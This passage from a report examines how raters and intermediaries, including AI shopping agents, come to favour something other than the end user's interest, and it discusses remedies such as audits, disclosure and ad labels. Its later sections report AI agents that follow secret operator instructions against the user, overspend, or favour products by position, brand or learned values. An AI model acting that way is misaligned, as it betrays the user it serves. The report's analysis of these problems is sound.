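where λ is the weight on the latest feedback. With λ at 0.1, a seller with a reputation of 0.80 that earns perfect feedback of 1 moves up to 0.82. If the feedback reflected speed instead of accuracy, reputation could still discourage a seller from running off with customers' money, but it would not reward more careful translation.

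### How people and agents describe the same shopping tasks

A small experiment with shoppers suggests how an agent's account of a service may differ from a person's. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. Each person did two of four tasks, such as finding a monitor for up to $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. An AI agent then did the same tasks in each person's role, using a description based on a survey of the person's background, habits and personality. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

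The person and the matching agent chose the same product in one of the 80 pairs, or 1.3 per cent. The agents could not predict a particular purchase, but they did not necessarily choose badly, because a shop as large as Amazon sells many similar products. In one pair, the person chose an LG 4K monitor and the agent an MSI one, and either might have suited the person well.

The written comments are more relevant to ratings. Both groups praised Rufus for saving time, but the agents were more uniformly positive and stressed how efficient and well organised it was. Some people complained that Rufus showed them clothes for the wrong gender, and others missed being able to see many products at once. The agents hardly ever reported such problems, so a company that read only their comments would have little reason to fix them.

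Agents rated their satisfaction with the chosen product at 3.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for people. The two groups' ratings of Rufus for helpfulness, trust and enjoyment did not differ significantly. These results do not suggest that agents simply flatter the service. The agents' satisfaction ratings varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.91 for people. If people's ratings varied because some purchases suited them better than others, the agents may have missed part of that difference.

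Each person and each agent rated only their own session. The people never saw what the agents had chosen, and nobody received a product, because the task ended once a product was in the shopping cart. The experiment therefore compares people and agents as shoppers, but it cannot show whether an agent's rating matches how the purchase turns out for the person it shops for.

### An experiment that would compare the ratings

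No published study seems to have made that comparison, although the field is new and one may exist. Anthropic's Project Deal came part of the way, since agents traded real belongings and people rated the deals. A full test would have the agent and the person rate the same purchase, separately and on the same questions:

| Dimension | What the agent can see | What the person can see after use |
|---|---|---|
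| Price | The payment and competing quotes | The payment |
| Speed | Reply and delivery times | Whether it arrived when needed |
| Accuracy of the description | The listing, and the product if it is digital | The product |
| Suitability | The person's stated requirements | Whether it did the job |
| Handling of problems | Messages from the seller | Whether the problem went away |

The agent would rate the purchase when it normally does, and the person would rate it after a few weeks of use, without seeing the agent's answers. The researchers would report the correlation between the two ratings for each dimension and overall. If the correlation were high for price and low for suitability, a later buyer could trust an agent's rating of price but not its rating of suitability.

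The agents should not choose all the suppliers, because they would then rate mostly suppliers they already favoured. For some purchases, the researchers could pick at random among acceptable suppliers. They would also have to make sure that no sponsor's instructions influenced the agents.

A low correlation could mean that the agent lacked information about the result or that it gave the result little weight. To find out which, the researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the agents how the purchase had turned out before they wrote their ratings. If these agents' overall ratings moved much closer to the person's, the main problem was missing information. If the ratings barely moved, the agents probably gave more weight to something else.

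People are not perfectly consistent either. Suppose people who rate the same purchase twice give answers that correlate at 0.7, and agents' repeated answers correlate at 0.9. Even if people's and agents' underlying judgements agreed perfectly, their ratings would correlate at only √(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.79. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to about 0.50 between the underlying judgements. For some purchases, the researchers would also need an expert's assessment, since a tenant who cannot read Spanish may be satisfied with a bad translation.

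The study would need many suppliers as well as many purchases. A reputation score averages a supplier's ratings, and averaging does not remove a preference that all the agents share. The researchers should therefore also compare the agents' average rating of each supplier with the people's average. With 40 suppliers, an observed correlation of 0.6 between those averages would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.77. Buying more from the same 40 suppliers would make each average more reliable but would leave most of that uncertainty.

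## Ways to bring ratings closer to the end user's result

The best evidence that reform can make ratings more honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chooses and pays. The end users are the people who live with the factory's smoke and waste water. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

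### Who picks, pays and checks the rater

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator and 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The other factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers' more closely.

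Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put 59 per cent of readings over it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the change did not come only from finding more honest auditors.

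The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not test random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements separately. They doubt that each would work alone. An auditor with a higher fee but no fear of checks could keep the money or share it with the factory. Two years may also be too short to show whether the engineers who repeat the measurements would eventually collude with the auditors.

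### How the rater earns money

The 2026 US law on pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) relies on flat fees, which remove the reward for steering but also any reward for extra effort. In Gujarat, auditors under the new rules received about 21,000 rupees more per factory than the usual price. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more, so an auditor paid a flat fee without checks would have earned most by inventing the figures.

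In the second year, the researchers kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees but paid 52,500 to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. Reported pollution at these factories had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories when the bonus began. The bonus probably made reports more accurate, although all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else may have contributed. Reports had already improved in the first year, when auditors earned nothing extra for accuracy but may have feared losing their place in the scheme.

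Paying estate agents a flat fee would remove a buyer's agent's reason to avoid homes that offer a low commission, but it would give a listing agent even less reason to wait for a better offer. The listing agent would earn nothing from a higher price and still spend perhaps $200 on each extra week of work. A seller could instead pay a small fee plus 20 per cent of anything above an agreed price. If the agent kept that whole share, waiting another week would be worthwhile once it raised the price by $1,000, compared with $13,333 under the usual commission. But the agent knows the market better than the seller and would gain by talking the seller into a low agreed price.

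### Telling the client about a conflict

Disclosure is cheaper than changing how intermediaries earn money, but it may make their advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The students saw each jar briefly from about three feet away, and received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives detailed results and repeats the experiment with the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh:

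| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: average error in estimates | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: advice minus adviser's own estimate | $1,142–$3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

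*In the house experiment, advisers who gained from accuracy disclosed this in one group and not in another, which gives the range in the first column.*

People who learned of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough. In the house experiment, disclosure led them to subtract about $14,400 more from the advice, while the advice rose by about $19,300. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have warned the client, and that they may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, like the rater in Crawford and Sobel's model.

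The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to underestimate the value of the coins in the jars, and exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The house experiment avoided this problem, and estimators were still worse off when advisers disclosed their conflict of interest.

Disclosure can help when advisers are free to turn down the payment that creates a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped other people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In another experiment, advisers could choose to earn money only if the estimate was accurate. Having to disclose the conflict cut the share of advisers who chose it from 63 to 33 per cent. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people whose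 estimates were within 10 dots of the correct number rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons.

Other experiments have found less harm from disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found as much deception and mistrust with disclosure as without it. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can increase or reduce bias, depending on whether advisers think their role is to put clients first. It typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers.

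*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that many of the favourable experiments made dishonest advice unrealistically easy to identify. In one, a client only had to ask for sanctions, and the system automatically punished any adviser who had lied. Cain has an interest in defending the original result, but the objection applies well to supplier ratings, because a purchasing officer who overrates a supplier that is easy to deal with may sincerely believe the grade, and nobody can easily prove it wrong.

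Outside the laboratory, intermediaries can switch to payments they do not have to disclose. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied life insurance in India, where a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one product. The agents began recommending other products with high commissions they did not have to disclose. Similarly, a rule that required pharmacy benefit managers to disclose their rebates but not their fees would encourage them to shift from rebates to fees.

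Clients may also learn about a conflict without acting on it. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in which patients received letters about their doctors' ties to industry. The letters informed patients, but the researchers concluded that disclosure could not be relied on to make patients allow for possible bias in their decisions.

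### A label the model cannot drop

After their census of ads in AI tools, Pouryousef and colleagues proposed a standard label for every paid item, because a model may leave a tool's own label out of its answer. The label would identify the item as an ad, name the advertiser, and give the reason the tool selected it, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The tool would send these facts as separate data fields, so the user's app could display them next to the item regardless of what the model wrote.

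If an agent recommends a $90 pair of running shoes, the app might show beside the answer that the shop pays the agent's operator 8 per cent and that the agent chose the shoes because the user mentioned marathons. An agent instructed to favour the shop could still praise the shoes, but it could not hide the payment.

The label would have to be part of the protocol that all the tools use. Pouryousef and colleagues found 173 advertising networks that serve AI agents, but only 10 servers mentioned one of them in their descriptions. A rule for advertising networks would miss most of the traceable ads, because operators inserted those themselves. Ordinary ad blockers would not help much, since a widely used blocklist recognised only 4.5 per cent of the ad links.

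A label from the app may also work better than an admission from the agent. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, note that people may take an adviser's disclosure as a sign of honesty. In their experiment, people discounted the advice more when advisers added that the law required the disclosure. With a standard label, users would similarly have no reason to credit the agent with being frank.

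The main weakness is that operators would fill in the fields themselves. An auditor could compare an operator's declarations with commission codes in the links, but would find no trace of a private payment for a higher ranking. The label would also not cover instructions from the company that runs the agent. The e-book trials suggested that knowing about an ad may not change a person's choice much. If the agent pays without asking, the user may not see the label until after the purchase.

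### Separate grades and a sample of results

Readers who see only a single grade have to accept the rater's priorities. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), a test of AI agents that book and buy for users, avoids this by scoring how faithfully an agent serves the user separately from how often it asks unnecessary questions. The scores are separate because users differ in how many interruptions they would accept to protect a personal detail.

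The purchasing officer could do the same. The officer's combined score was s = 0.8e + 0.6q, where e is ease of dealing and q is cleaning quality. Suppose Firm A is 1.5 standard deviations above average in ease and average in cleaning, while Firm B is 0.5 below average in ease and 1.5 above in cleaning. Firm A then has the higher combined score, 1.2 to 0.5. With separate grades, a patient could ignore ease and choose Firm B, which scores 1.5 in cleaning to Firm A's 0. A hospital that gave ease a quarter of the weight and cleaning the rest would also choose Firm B, which would score 1.0 to Firm A's 0.375.

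Separate grades take almost no effort to collect, but they help only if the officer can judge quality separately from ease. The US contractor database CPARS already has a grade for each, yet an official who never visits the wards may base both on the same phone calls. In the worst case, the officer's "quality" grade is still a mix of ease and quality, 0.8e + 0.6q.

A sample of end users' results can reveal this and correct it. A group of hospitals could pick some of its cleaning firms at random, measure bacteria on their wards and find the weights on the two grades that best predict the measurements. If the grades and measurements had no random error, it would find

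quality = 1.67 × quality grade − 1.33 × ease grade

Dividing the officer's quality grade by 0.6 gives q + 1.33e, and subtracting 1.33e leaves q. The hospitals can work out the officer's weights from the sample, but they also need the separate ease grade. With only the combined score, they could use the sample to predict quality of 1.2 from a firm that scores 2, but the order of the firms would not change, and Firm A would still rank above Firm B.

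Random errors make the correction less exact. Suppose the quality grade is the average of grades from twenty officers, with the same noise as before, the ease grade is exact, and each ward measurement has a random error with a variance of 0.5. Without correction, the grade correlates with quality at 0.59. Correcting it with a sample of ten firms would raise the correlation to just under 0.9, and a sample of thirty would raise it to about 0.92, close to the maximum of 0.94.

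If checking a firm cost $500 and the hospitals used 200 firms, checking them all would cost $100,000, while checking a sample of thirty would cost $15,000. Spread over fifty new contracts a year, the sample would cost $300 per contract. With it, a hospital that picks the best-scoring of ten firms would get cleaning 1.42 standard deviations above average instead of 0.91. The sample is worth its cost if one standard deviation of cleaning quality is worth more than about $590 per contract. These prices are illustrative, but a modest sample can be a good investment when many buyers use the same scores, because its cost is spread over all their contracts.

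In Gujarat, engineers repeated 20 per cent of the measurements. They found that auditors' readings under the old rules were 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the regulator could have used that figure to correct the reports it did not check.

The sample has to be random, because people who complain are not typical. Firms should not know which wards the hospitals will check. Hospitals would also need to repeat the sampling, since officers may grade differently once they know that someone adjusts their scores. Results can take time to appear, as with the mistranslated lease, and meanwhile other buyers may hire the same supplier.

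### The duty of loyalty

The law imposes a general duty of loyalty to a client because nobody can list every possible conflict in advance. The duty covers even acts that the client never thought to forbid. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a client authorises a human agent to spend $10,000 on 100 widgets. If the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not charge $10,000 and keep the difference.

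Developers usually train AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai argue that these goals do not cover loyalty. The agent that paid $450 for an item on sale at $425 was still helpful and did no obvious harm, because it stayed within the user's limit.

The company that runs an agent can make it disloyal through secret instructions in the system prompt. Riedl and Desai cite the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which the company has since revised. That version ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. In one example, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product. That may be appropriate for a shop's own assistant, which represents the seller. But if a company offers the agent as the user's personal shopper, the same instruction makes it work partly for the company.

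An agent could also be disloyal without any commercial instruction. Riedl and Desai imagine one that buys a more expensive record player because the seller opposes animal cruelty, which the model learned to value in training. The user might share that value but did not ask the agent to spend more money on it.

Riedl and Desai propose that developers train agents to be loyal to the user except where this would break the law. Such a duty would be harder to enforce on an AI agent than on a person, because a court can't fine or imprison software. It is unsettled whether the company that trained the model or the one that deployed it would be liable. Riedl and Desai think courts may be more lenient with companies that take precautions. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on a system that dealt with counterfeit goods, among other things, and won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller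 Tiffany.

The duty protects the client, so a PBM that was loyal to an insurer could still prefer a drug that costs the patient more. The duty fits AI buyer agents better, because their client is also the end user. But someone would still have to keep a record of the offers and instructions the agent received, or the user would have no reason to suspect a breach.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

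When a rater gains from speed, the most direct remedy is to pay it for a better result, for example by giving the estate agent a share of the price above an agreed level. Disclosing the incentive would add little, because most sellers already know that their agent earns nothing until the house sells. An AI buyer agent that stops too soon needs a procedure rather than a bonus. It could, for example, verify its choice before it pays, which was part of what helped in the CAVEAT shops.

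An officer's preference for suppliers who are easy to deal with is harder to remove. The officer has no payment to disclose, and may already earn a fixed salary and be entirely loyal to the hospital. Bringing in another officer at random would not help if that officer has the same preference. Separate grades and unannounced checks of the wards are more promising because they reduce the preference's effect on the score even if the officer still has it.

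When suppliers pay the rater, the Gujarat experiment supports having someone else pay instead and check the rater's work. If that is impractical, disclosing the payments is the alternative, and it is most likely to help where intermediaries can win business by refusing them. Neither remedy is enough for drug benefits, where the patient's share of the cost also has to depend on the net price.

A preference that a model acquired in training involves no payment, so changing fees or disclosing them would not affect it. Instructions may help only a little. Liu gave two models a checklist of what loyal service required, and separately tried removing promotional labels, reviews and optional form fields from their input. Neither change raised the success rate by more than 9 percentage points, although a simple rule-based program completed every task correctly.

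If an agent prefers products in a certain position on the page, an app could have it make the same choice several times with the products in different orders. If the choice changed with the order, the user would know that position had influenced the agent. This takes more computing, and it would not detect a preference for famous brands, because the agent would choose them in any order. To detect that preference, a developer would have to hide the brand names or compare the agent's choices with how satisfied users were after using the products.
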